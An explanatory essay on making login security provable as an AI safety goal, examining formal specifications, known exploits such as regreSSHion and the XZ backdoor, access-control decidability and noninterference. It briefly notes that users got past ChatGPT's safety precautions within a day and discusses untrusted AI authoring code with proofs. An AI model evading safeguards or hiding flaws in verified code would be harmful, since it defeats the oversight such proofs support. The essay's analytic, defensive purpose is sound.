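# Provably secure computing as an AI safety goal: can "no access without valid credentials" be proved?

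## The proposal and the argument behind it

Provable cybersecurity aims to build computer systems with a mathematical proof that certain kinds of attack on them cannot succeed. Computer scientists have worked on proofs about programs since Alan Turing's first attempts in the 1940s, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist at Beneficial AI Research in Palo Alto, propose provable cybersecurity as an early and useful step towards safe AI. They argue more broadly that powerful AI should be deployed only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

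Nobody knows how to express most of what that would require in mathematics ("don't drive humanity extinct" is their example), so they list some easier problems to start with. The first is provable cybersecurity, followed by securing blockchains, privacy protocols and critical infrastructure. They complain that embarrassing flaws keep turning up even in fundamental components such as ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer, and bash, the program that reads and carries out typed commands on most Linux systems. Yet they write that it is "quite easy" to produce a formal specification stating that it is "impossible to gain access to a computer without valid credentials".

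Their references show that the two flaws are Heartbleed and Shellshock, both made public in 2014. Shellshock let an attacker run commands on a machine by hiding them in text that bash read as settings. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, and not in ssh. This error barely affects the general point, since both flaws went unnoticed for years in code that ran on a large share of the world's servers.

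Tegmark and Omohundro want the proof for two reasons. First, malicious use is one way AI could lead to disaster, so stopping outsiders from breaking into computers to steal or exploit powerful AI systems is worthwhile in itself. Second, getting AI to write software with proofs attached, on problems that are easy to specify, would be a step towards the much harder job of building an AI with proofs about its own behaviour.

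*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, uses a similar phrase: "machines provably impossible to login to without correct credentials". It lists these machines as "low-hanging fruit", along with DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and cites the 2023 paper for details.

The proposal has since grown. In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine AI systems that use the world's existing code and documentation to generate provably secure replacements, so that software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described work on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal.

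One example is a server that holds the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware. A few administrators are allowed to log in over ssh. Each keeps a private key, a long secret number, and the server stores a matching public key. At login, the administrator's computer uses the private key to sign a message tied to that session, and the server checks the signature with the public key, so the private key is never sent. Applied here, Tegmark and Omohundro's property is that nobody opens a session on the server without a valid key.

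### Specification, proof and adversary

A formal specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what a system must or must never do. Consider this requirement for a server: in every possible run, if a session opens for an account, then earlier in that run the server received a signature that verifies against a public key listed for that account. This is closer to a formal specification than "the server is secure", but terms such as "session", "listed" and "run" still need exact definitions.

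Formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of what a program does meets the program's formal specification. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker confirms that it does.

Testing a program means running it on some chosen inputs and looking at what happens. Signatures for one widely used type of ssh key are 64 bytes long, so there are 2<sup>512</sup> possible signatures, a number with 155 digits. A tester can send the server billions of invalid signatures, see them all refused, and still have tried almost none of the possibilities. A proof covers every possible signature by treating the signature as an unknown, like the *x* in algebra, and showing that every path through the code that ends in an open session includes a successful check.

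The gap matters most when somebody is trying to break the system. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a car that drives a million miles without trouble gives decent evidence of a low failure rate on similar roads. But an attacker searches for an input that works rather than sampling inputs at random. Dalrymple and colleagues also recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

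Tegmark and Omohundro extend this with an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. A computer has only finitely many states, so if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it. This is correct for a finite machine with an exact description. But a safety property that nobody has proved yet may still have a proof, and most of the world's software has not been proved safe.

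A proof too long for a person to read can still be trusted, because a simple program can check it in a single pass. Finding the proof is much harder. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. If each position can hold one of two symbols, there are 2<sup>100</sup> strings of length 100, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A prover can reduce the search by splitting the problem into two parts. If each part has a proof of length 50, there are only 2<sup>50</sup> + 2<sup>50</sup> candidates to look through, about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. The checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

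So people can accept a proof from a source they do not trust, including an AI, as long as they trust the checker and understand the specification. Checking the proof does not show that the specification is correct.

A security proof also needs an adversary model, a stated list of what an attacker can see, send, compute and touch. For the server, the model might assume that the attacker can read all network traffic, send any message, and use as much computing power as anyone could realistically assemble, but cannot open the case. A proof based on that model gives no assurance against an attacker who can open the case. Cryptographers have long worked this way, and Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware engineers to do the same.

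Omohundro and Tegmark use "provable" for security against adversaries of very different strengths. In online discussion, Omohundro describes the aim as designing systems so that adversaries "in a specified class" provably cannot break stated criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. In the thread under the 2024 post, he adds that for the most critical infrastructure the class should include every agent that obeys the laws of physics. Tegmark had already used "provable" in this strongest sense in an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI* (2023), to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. Securing a system against every physically possible attacker is a vastly bigger undertaking than securing it against a specified class, which is ordinary cryptographic practice.

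### Proof-carrying code

The proposal relies on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the late 1990s. Proof-carrying code is a program delivered with a proof that it meets a stated specification. The receiving machine holds the specification and a proof checker, and it runs the program only if the proof passes the check. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or why. Necula's early applications dealt with modest properties such as type safety, roughly the guarantee that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think machine learning can now extend the method much further, since it can find proofs too complex for people to find. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

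They divide the work into four steps:

1. Discover the algorithms and knowledge that the task requires.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets it.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

They say machine learning already outperforms people at the first step for many tasks, but what it learns remains inaccessible inside neural networks. They want humans to stay in charge of the second step, with AI assisting. They consider the third and fourth steps the hard ones, and hope AI will soon do both quickly and at scale. They would prefer that AI do these two steps together, since building a program and its proof side by side is often easier than proving something about finished code.

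The login server is an easy case for this scheme, so if the method fails there, it seems unlikely to work on an AI. The first step is mostly done, because cryptographers worked out public-key login long ago. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that the AI people finally deploy be mostly ordinary verified software, with its knowledge extracted from neural networks. They call this part of the plan controversial, but the login server avoids it because login software is already ordinary software.

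Dalrymple and colleagues place the idea in a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. Each approach has a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model). The guarantee can be a full proof or only a bound on the probability of failure. For the server, the specification is the rule about sessions and keys, and the verifier is the proof checker together with whatever found the proof. The world model would contain the adversary model and the assumptions about hardware; in their example of translating code between programming languages, the world model includes what an attacker can and cannot do. They grade specifications from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything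 humans might want. A rule about logins would presumably be at level 3, for hand-written specifications of limited properties. They describe provable cybersecurity as one of several partial successes that may be feasible even if the programme's more ambitious goals are not.

### Five premises

Tegmark and Omohundro do not set their case out in numbered steps. Reconstructed, it needs these five:

1. People can state the property formally, and easily. This is the "quite easy" claim. The 2023 paper does not write the specification out.

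2. With AI's help, people can soon produce real software that satisfies the property, with a checked proof. In 2023 the evidence came from mathematics: Tegmark and Omohundro cite a system from Meta that proved 82.6% of MetaMath theorems, up from 56.5% for an OpenAI system two years earlier. By November 2025 Tegmark had figures for programs. Given only a specification, AI produced code and a valid proof in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust, a language for systems software, and 27% in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Success rates on a set of programming problems are some distance from a finished ssh server, but they are evidence of the right kind.

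3. The machine behaves as the proof assumes. A proof concerns a model, and the chips, memory and compiler have to match it. Tegmark and Omohundro's answer is provably compliant hardware, which can act only as a checked formal specification allows. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to count the remaining doubt: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at one in a million per day, ten years of operation comes to about 99.6%. The trouble is that ε has to hold up against someone who is hunting for the days on which the model fails.

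4. No adversary, however capable, can do the provably impossible. This is what sets the proposal apart from ordinary good security, and the reason it appeals to people who worry about superintelligence.

5. Keeping outsiders out makes AI safer. No theorem bears on this one. It depends on how much of the danger comes from outsiders in the first place. Tegmark and Omohundro's own example of escaped weights is a Meta model that leaked within a week of the company giving academic researchers access, presumably by way of someone with permission to have it.

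The first four premises yield the technical conclusion that nobody without a valid key gets into the server, and the fifth makes that conclusion matter for AI. A flawless proof may still prove the wrong thing if the first premise is false, or describe a different machine if the third is false. Tegmark and Omohundro's second reason, practice, requires less to be true, because writing verified login software could teach AI systems to produce proof-carrying code even if keeping outsiders out did little for safety.

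A fairly small group of people has argued over these premises in papers, talks and long comment threads. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Omohundro traces his side of the idea to a paper he wrote in 2013. Ben Goldhaber, who directed the AI safety workspace FAR.Labs until early 2025, co-wrote both the guaranteed safe AI paper and the 2024 restatement. Andrew Dickson published a long critique of the programme in August 2024. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, then at the AI company Anthropic, turned down an offer to co-author the guaranteed safe AI paper and has a bet with Goldhaber about whether anyone will build a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, came to the question after years of work with security proofs in cryptography.

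## Writing "no access without valid credentials" as a formal specification

Tegmark and Omohundro do not define "access" or "valid". A rule about traces can give both words an exact meaning. A trace is the sequence of events in one run of the server, and four kinds of event are enough to start with:

- present(*s*, *c*): session *s* presents credential *c*.
- read(*s*, *r*): session *s* reads resource *r*, such as the file that holds the weights.
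- logout(*s*): session *s* ends.
- revoke(*a*, *r*): account *a* loses the right to *r*, because an administrator deletes its key or its permission.

A session is one connection to the server, with its own identifier. A credential is valid for an account if it is a signature over the session's identifier that verifies against a public key listed for the account. An account is permitted a resource if a table on the server pairs the two. For now, access means only a read event.

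The entry rule, as it will be called from here on, must hold for every trace *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, … that the server can produce:

> ∀ *j*, *s*, *r*: if *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = read(*s*, *r*), then ∃ *i* < *j*, *c*, *a* such that *e*<sub>*i*</sub> = present(*s*, *c*) ∧ valid<sub>*i*</sub>(*c*, *a*) ∧ permitted<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*, *r*), and no *e*<sub>*k*</sub> with *i* < *k* < *j* is logout(*s*) or revoke(*a*, *r*).

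Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and". The formula means that whenever a session reads a resource, the same session earlier presented a credential that was valid at that moment for an account with permission to read the resource, with no logout or revocation in between.

That took a few lines, so "quite easy" is fair so far. Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, get a cruder version into a single line of temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about what holds at every moment or at some later one:

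> □(¬AUTH ∧ PROT → ¬ACCESSOK)

The specification requires that at every moment (□), if nobody has authenticated and the resource is protected, no read succeeds. A toy example is a file reader with two states. In the locked state, a read request returns an error. A credential moves the machine to the unlocked state, where reads succeed, and a second credential locks it again. This machine satisfies the specification. If a designer changes one response so that a read succeeds in the locked state, a model checker (a program that explores every reachable state) will report a violation. The specification was also checked against models of two real devices, an electronic passport and a car's control unit.

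Rules of this kind also suit automated analysis. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a policy language that can express "authenticate before access". A program can always decide certain basic questions about policies in this language, such as whether a policy rules anything out at all. If policies could use two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero, no program could always decide that question. The entry rule is a trace property, meaning that a checker can judge it one run at a time. Barthe (2026) notes in *Formalization of Security* that program verification has traditionally concentrated on trace properties, though many security properties involve comparing runs.

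Even so, whoever writes the rule has to make choices that the English sentence left open. OpenSSH, the most widely used ssh server, checks a key when a session opens and does not close the session if someone later deletes the key. An ordinary OpenSSH server therefore breaks the entry rule, so either the server has to change or the rule has to drop its clause about revocation. An administrator who gains a permission during a session also has to log in again before using it, which is irritating but probably harmless.

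### Hard cases

A server that is unplugged from the network or refuses everybody satisfies the entry rule, because it never produces a read event. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem in another example, a lock that opens "iff a correct key is used", where "iff" (if and only if) also requires the lock to open for the right key. Their sentence about logins only forbids access without valid credentials. A service rule would add that when a session with a valid credential asks for a resource its account is permitted, the server eventually provides it. Nobody can prove this for a network whose cables an attacker can cut, so the service rule needs the condition that messages arrive.

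Specifications that are true for empty reasons are a known hazard. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, recall a textbook specification of a database of people to which nobody can ever add an entry, because the database starts empty and each new person needs a father and a mother already in it. Marksteiner and colleagues' formula has a similar weakness, because it is true of any server whose owner declares that no resource is protected. Proving that P can happen for every rule of the form "if P then Q" takes little work and catches many of these cases.

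Contradictory specifications are worse, since anything follows from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin give one in which a number must equal both 0 and 1, and most tools for their method report it as "100% proven". Trying to write the program exposes the problem, because no program can satisfy the specification. But at some levels the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products, require only a formal security policy, not a formally derived program.

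A credential can be valid and still provide no security. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that for 15 years the code that guarded against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was "00000000", though the US Air Force has denied this. If the story is true, the launch system may still have satisfied its entry rule, since nobody could launch without entering the code. The specification can require every credential to come from a generator of long random keys, and the login server can refuse passwords altogether. That helps a great deal, but a trace in which an attacker guesses a key by luck still satisfies the entry rule. Ruling out lucky guesses requires a statement about probability and computing power.

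In July 2024 the security company Qualys published a flaw in OpenSSH that it named regreSSHion. By default the server gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, an alarm interrupts the server to run a routine, which in the flawed versions called functions that are unsafe to call during an interruption. An attacker who timed the interruption well could corrupt the server's memory and run their own code with full administrator rights. On a 32-bit Linux system, Qualys needed about 10,000 attempts on average to hit the right moment, and six to eight hours to get in. OpenSSH's developers had fixed essentially the same flaw in 2006, but a change in 2020 brought it back.

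The attacker in this case never logs in. Whether the attack breaks the entry rule depends on which reads the events record. If read(*s*, *r*) covers only the reads that the server performs for a session, the attacker's code produces no such event, because it runs inside the server program and belongs to no session. The trace then satisfies the rule even though the attacker has copied the weights.

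Extending the rule to every read of the weights by any program on the machine would forbid too much, because the program that runs the model for its users and the backup program both have to read the weights without logging in over ssh. So the specification has to list the programs that may read the weights without a session, and specify the behavior of each so that none passes the weights on to unauthorized people. It also has to cover the operating system, which controls what each program can access, so it ends up covering most of the machine.

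Jaeger and Hardin show that a specification can miss what happens between the events it records. They specify an airlock whose two doors must never be open together. A malicious developer writes the operation that opens the first door so that, under a secret condition, it also opens the second, waits, and locks it again before finishing. The proof still succeeds, because their method checks the doors only at the end of each operation. They warn that a system with interruptions needs a finer model, and an interruption caused regreSSHion. A proof about the real OpenSSH program, with interruptions included in the model, ought to have failed at the faulty routine, while a proof about the login protocol alone would not have revealed the fault.

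Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools, and then put a back door into two releases in early 2024. On Linux systems where the ssh server loads the XZ library, the back door took over a routine used in checking keys and ran any command signed with a private key that presumably only the attacker held. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

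From the outside, this looks like sound public-key authentication, because the attacker presents a credential that nobody else can forge and the back door ignores everyone who lacks it. If "valid" means "the server accepts it", the back door satisfies the entry rule, and so would a server that accepts any credential. In Marksteiner and colleagues' toy example, AUTH becomes true whenever the machine responds OK to a credential, so the one-line rule holds however carelessly the machine checks. They add a separate rule that the system must never accept an invalid key, but somebody still has to specify which keys are invalid.

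The entry rule above does better, because it defines validity by the list of public keys and not by the server's answer. The attacker's key was not on the list. But lists change, and an attacker who gets in once can add a key and return as a legitimate user. This calls for an enrolment rule:

> If *e*<sub>*j*</sub> = enrol(*s*, *key*, *a*), then session *s* earlier presented a credential valid for an account permitted to change the keys of *a*, with no logout or revocation in between.

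By induction, every key on the list then traces back to the initial keys. No theorem can establish that the initial keys were the right ones, since a person typed them in.

Account recovery complicates the same rule. Suppose an administrator loses the laptop that holds her private key. If a colleague enrols a new key for her, the enrolment rule covers it, although the colleague has to be sure that the request really came from her. Many services instead email a link to anyone who claims to have forgotten a password. Control of a mailbox then works as a credential, so the specification has to include the mail provider and its own account recovery process. Tegmark and Omohundro list password resets among the things to secure, but under privacy protocols rather than logins. The strict alternative is to allow no recovery, but then losing a few laptops could permanently lock everyone out of the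 weights.

### Credentials and people

The entry rule requires that anyone who gets in has presented a valid credential, but not that they are the authorised person. In *Programs as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) want access limited to the authorised person. In their example, a user logs in to a server with a password, and only the user who created the account should gain access to it.

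They then describe an attack in which the user's first message reaches an adversary instead of the server. The adversary replies with a public key and claims to be the server. The user checks this key with three notaries, services that vouch for which key belongs to which server, and all three falsely confirm it. The user then encrypts the password with the adversary's key and sends it to the adversary, who uses it to log in to the real server. The user and the server have both followed their programs throughout, yet the adversary has gained access with a valid credential.

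This attack would not work on the example server, because public-key login sends no secret that an adversary could reuse. But a thief who copies the key file gets the same result. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a specification about credentials in order to keep outsiders out. Proving that it does so requires a further premise, that only the owner of an account can produce its credentials. No event inside the server can confirm this premise, because the signature the server receives doesn't show who sent it.

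### What the specification leaves open

A specification can also fail by omission. Jaeger and Hardin work with the B Method, in which a developer writes an abstract description of a program and then refines it in steps into real code. Refinement means that the code allows only behaviour that the abstract description allows. They specify a file system with users, files and access rights, including an operation that reads a file:

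- Precondition: the file exists and the user exists.
- If the user has the right to read the file, return its contents.
- Otherwise, return an empty result.

This does not cover a request for a file that does not exist, although it looks complete and seems to describe an operation that changes nothing. Jaeger and Hardin imagine a malicious developer who handles existing files exactly as specified but exploits this gap. When a request names a missing file, the program creates a new file containing a secret, readable only by a user the developer has invented. The program leaves this file out of the system's count of files, so the file is virtually invisible. The omission breaks the specification's requirement that the count be correct.

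A proof checker still accepts the program. In the B Method, the caller is responsible for meeting a precondition, and the specification guarantees nothing if the caller doesn't meet it. For callers written in B, there must be a proof that the file exists before they request it, but an attacker's requests come from outside and have no such proof.

To fix this, Jaeger and Hardin replace the precondition with an ordinary test inside the operation, which carries out the rest only if the file and the user exist. In B, if the test fails and the specification gives no alternative, the program must do nothing, so the developer cannot choose another behavior. The two versions differ by a single keyword, PRE or IF, and a reader who does not know the method could easily miss the difference.

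The malicious developer they describe is relevant to proof-carrying code because the code's author may be an AI that nobody trusts. For the login server, the specification must define what happens when a client names an account that doesn't exist, sends a signature of the wrong length, sends messages in the wrong order or connects while the disk is full. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to help people close such gaps, but an AI that nobody trusts to write code is also hard to trust with this task.

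### Changing who may do what

The entry rule relies on a table of permissions, and on most systems users can change that table. In the standard treatment, *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), the table is an access matrix with a row for each subject (a user or a running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. Subjects change the matrix through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are in certain cells, then carries out a fixed list of primitive operations. The six primitive operations are entering a right, deleting a right, creating a subject, creating an object, destroying a subject, and destroying an object.

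In their example Sam creates two files, Code and Data. The command for creating a file also makes its creator the owner, and an owner can confer other rights. Sam lets Joe execute Code and read Data, which leaves this matrix:

| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The cells of the matrix show who currently has each right. Harrison and colleagues asked whether, given a matrix and a set of commands, some sequence of those commands could ever put a particular right in a cell that did not contain it before. They call a system safe for that right if no sequence could, and they proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system.

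The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. As *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) summarises it, subjects stand for the tape's cells, rights stand for its symbols and the machine's state, and commands carry out the machine's steps. The tape can grow because commands can create subjects. The right in question leaks only if the machine reaches a chosen final state. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any computation finishes, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

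This result does not rule out a specification that covers changes of rights. Harrison and colleagues stress that people may still be able to prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a whole class of systems. They compare the problem to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people have proved that the grammars of real programming languages are unambiguous. The proof also uses a very artificial construction that no one would use to build a real access-control system.

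Researchers have since mapped some of the systems for which the question has an answer:

- **One operation per command.** Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, a set of lecture slides, explains why it works: a command that creates a subject cannot also give it rights, so all new subjects are alike and a search needs to add only one. The restriction is severe, however. Creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations, so even Sam and Joe's system falls outside.
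- **Take-grant systems**, in which rights spread only along links marked "take" or "grant". The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system, also from 1976, whose safety a program can decide in time proportional to its size. *Analysis of access in the Take-Grant model* (2012) gives a limit of order *N*<sup>4</sup> for checking a system with *N* subjects and objects. For a thousand of them that is around 10<sup>12</sup> steps, which is feasible.
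- **A current standard.** Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, studied the Next Generation Access Control model, which the American National Standards Institute publishes. With one operation per command and a fixed pool of possible users and files, safety is decidable but coNP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their algorithm has a worst case of roughly 1.45<sup>*n*</sup> steps, where *n* counts the possible links in the policy, against 2<sup>*n*</sup> for a naive search. Everyday rules push it towards the worst case, such as the rule that nobody may both prepare and authorise a pay cheque.

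Outside these classes, an analyst can search for a sequence of commands that leaks the right, as *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes. Finding one proves the system unsafe, but failing to find one does not prove it safe.

For the login server, the simplest way to avoid the problem is to fix the table of permissions at setup and provide no command that changes it. Checking who can gain a right then only requires reading the table. But the administrators of a real server usually have root access, which lets them run any program and rewrite any table, and Harrison and colleagues explicitly leave root out of their Unix example. If root is included, whether a right can leak depends on what arbitrary programs do.

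Defining "leak" was also harder than it looked. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, one of them in a proof that several textbooks had reprinted. They also found that the original definition gives odd results. In their example, Alice owns one file and can create more. When she creates a file she gains ownership of it, so the right to own leaks and the system is unsafe. The same system is safe for the right to read, because only someone who can already read a file can pass that right on, and nobody can read anything. The trouble comes partly from the word "before" in "where it was not before", which could mean just before the command or at the very start. Tripunitara and Li end up with six versions of safety. Experts took thirty years to notice this ambiguity, so "quite easy" probably applies only to a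 first draft of the specification.

The most famous specification that permits too much is a model for military computers that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published at the MITRE Corporation around 1973. It gives every subject a clearance and every object a classification. *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties* (Cristiá and Rossi, 2020) restates the model's two conditions. Under the security condition, a subject can read an object only if the subject's clearance is at least as high as the object's classification and covers all of the object's categories. Under the \*-property (pronounced "star property"), a subject that is reading secret objects cannot at the same time write to less secret ones, where it could leave copies. Bell and LaPadula proved that each of their ten rules preserves both conditions, so a system that starts in a secure state and follows such rules stays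 secure. Cristiá and Rossi had a program prove the individual steps.

In the 1980s John McLean, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, answered with System Z. It has one rule. When a subject requests any kind of access to an object, System Z lowers every subject and object to the lowest level and grants the request. All levels are then equal, so both conditions hold. They hold in every state that System Z can reach, so the theorem applies in full, even though any subject can read any object.

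McLean argued that conditions on states do not restrict how a system moves between them. One of Bell and LaPadula's own ten rules replaces all the security levels at once. The usual fix, called tranquillity, forbids or restricts changes of level while the system is running.

A login server can fail in the same way as System Z. Whenever a client connects, such a server adds the client's public key to an administrator's list, checks the client's signature against that list, finds it valid and opens a session. Every trace of this server satisfies the entry rule. Only the enrolment rule excludes it, so that rule is as important as the entry rule, but Tegmark and Omohundro's sentence neither states nor implies it.

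### One interface and every interface

In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) built a verified gate for a single interface, web requests. A policy lists which roles may use which methods on which web addresses. A request passes if at least one rule matches its address and method, and the session's role and permissions are sufficient. They proved that the gate's code accepts a request exactly when the policy does, for every policy in their restricted language, every request and every session. A tool turns the 245-line specification into about 4,000 lines of C, and an automatic prover does the proofs. An owner can edit the content of the rules without redoing the proofs.

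The claim is that the gate enforces its policy faithfully, not that the policy is a good one. It also depends on the login being correct, because a separate, unverified program assigns each session its role. That program is isolated so that it can't corrupt the gate, but if it gives a stranger the role of administrator, the gate will let the stranger through.

The flaws that prompted the work of Iammongkol and colleagues let attackers bypass a login. In 2024, the management page of Palo Alto Networks firewalls accepted a header (a line of text at the start of a web request) as evidence that the user had logged in, but attackers could write the header themselves. In 2025, attackers got past the same page's login because two layers of software interpreted a web address differently. A similar flaw in Cisco's firewalls that year bypassed the patch for a 2018 flaw. According to the researchers,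 the policies were right in all these cases, and the faults were in the code between the network and the policy.

An entry rule for what Tegmark and Omohundro call "a computer" has to hold at every such point. On the example server these include ssh, the keyboard and screen, the management chip that lets a data centre restart the machine remotely, the software updater, the backup system and the program that runs the model. Each has its own events and its own definition of a valid credential, and needs its own enrolment rule. The rule for ssh fits in a few lines, but the list of interfaces has no clear end, and a proof checker won't detect that one has been left out.

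## Leaks that an entry rule does not forbid

Even if somebody listed every interface of the server and proved an entry rule for each one, the server could still leak secrets. An entry rule restricts which sessions may read a resource, but it doesn't restrict what the server's other outputs depend on, so even a list of user names can carry a secret.

### A login manager that gives away the password

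Jaeger and Hardin specify a small login manager in the B Method. It stores a set of accounts, a password for each account, and the name of whoever is logged in. Only the login operation mentions the passwords, and a reader could easily take this to mean that they stay confidential. Another operation lists the accounts:

- If nobody is logged in, return an empty list.
- Otherwise, return a list that contains every account once and nothing else.

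A set has no order, so the specification leaves the order of the list to the programmer. The malicious developer writes a version that treats the administrator's password as a number and compares it with a variable called *guess*. If the password is smaller than *guess*, the program sorts the list in ascending order; otherwise, it uses descending order. Both lists contain the right accounts, so the proof of correctness succeeds.

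Jaeger and Hardin give no figures, but suppose there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible passwords, about a trillion. An attacker with an ordinary account lists the accounts while *guess* is 2<sup>39</sup>, and their order shows which half of the range holds the password. The program then moves *guess* to the middle of that half, and each further call halves the range again. After 40 calls only one password remains. Trying passwords at the login screen would take about 2<sup>39</sup> attempts on average, or 17 years at a thousand attempts per second. Ten accounts can appear in about 3.6 million different orders, so a version that used more of these orders could reveal the whole password in two calls.

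The attacker then logs in as the administrator with the correct password. None of this breaks the entry rule, because the attacker had a valid credential for the ordinary account while listing the accounts, and one for the administrator's account afterwards.

One fix is to prescribe the order, for example by requiring an ascending list. This works for the login manager, but Jaeger and Hardin consider it impractical as a general method. Somebody would have to find and remove every free choice in the specification, and no program can always decide whether any remain. Free choices can also reappear during development, when a programmer picks a concrete way to store abstract data.

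Their second version instead requires the list to be a fixed function of the set of accounts. This stops the order from depending on the password, but the running time still can. The malicious developer makes the program wait 10 units of time if the password is smaller than *guess* and 20 if it isn't, then return the correct list. An attacker can find the password by timing the same 40 calls. The program also writes the password, in coded form, to the memory reserved for the list, then overwrites it. Anything that can read that memory before the overwrite can recover the password. The proof succeeds again, because refinement in B compares only inputs and final outputs.

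### Noninterference

A specification that rules out these leaks has to restrict what an observer's view depends on. The standard definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from the users of a system, let purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*) be the same sequence with every command from group *G* deleted, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the system has carried out *w*. Group *G* does not interfere with *u* if:

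> ∀ *w*: out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge<sub>*G*</sub>(*w*), *u*)

In other words, *u* cannot tell whether the members of *G* did anything. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, Goguen and Meseguer thought security policies should be easy to state, and their policy fits on one line.

For secret data, as opposed to secret activity, researchers use a close relative of this definition. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, write it for a program *P* and two starting memories:

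> ∀ *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>: if *M*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *M*<sub>2</sub>, then *P*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) =<sub>L</sub> *P*(*M*<sub>2</sub>)

Here =<sub>L</sub> means that two memories agree on everything the observer may see. So if two runs start with the same public data and different secrets, they must end with the same public data. The first malicious login manager fails this test. If two copies of it differ only in the administrator's password, with one password below *guess* and the other above it, an ordinary user who asks both copies for the accounts gets them in opposite orders.

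The second malicious version fails only if the observer's view includes time. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function covers everything the system gives its users, and they don't describe what users learn in other ways. Sabelfeld and Myers compare only runs that finish, so a program that hangs whenever the password is below *guess* would satisfy their definition even though each run reveals whether it is.

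The constant-time policy, which Barthe describes, is a common way to bring time into the definition. The model adds to the observer's view which way the program goes at every branch and which address it uses whenever it reads or writes memory. Some versions also add the size of the numbers in arithmetic operations that take longer for larger numbers. Noninterference must then hold for this larger view. The malicious login manager fails because it branches on a comparison with the password, and it would fail even if both branches took equally long. Whether a real processor reveals only what the model lists depends on the hardware.

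### Comparing runs

A single trace of the malicious login manager contains nothing wrong. A user logs in, asks for the accounts and gets a correct list in ascending order. The fault is that a different password would have produced a different order, which a single trace cannot show.

Noninterference is therefore not a trace property like the entry rule. It is a hyperproperty, a term that Clarkson and Schneider introduced in *Hyperproperties* (2009). A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all of the system's traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each of which is a set of traces. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined needed a hyperproperty. In practice, an auditor could read the complete log of a server's operation and still be unable to tell whether the server satisfies noninterference.

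Proving it looks harder too, because the proof has to consider every pair of runs. A technique called self-composition reduces this to a proof about single runs. It places two copies of the program one after the other, with the variables in the second copy renamed so that the copies cannot affect each other. The proof must then show that if the public variables of the two copies match at the start, they match at the end. This is a statement about single runs of the doubled program, so existing verification methods apply. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same approach works with *k* copies for any property whose violations can always be shown with *k* finite runs. One such property is that a system that splits a secret into *k* shares never outputs all of them, even over several runs.

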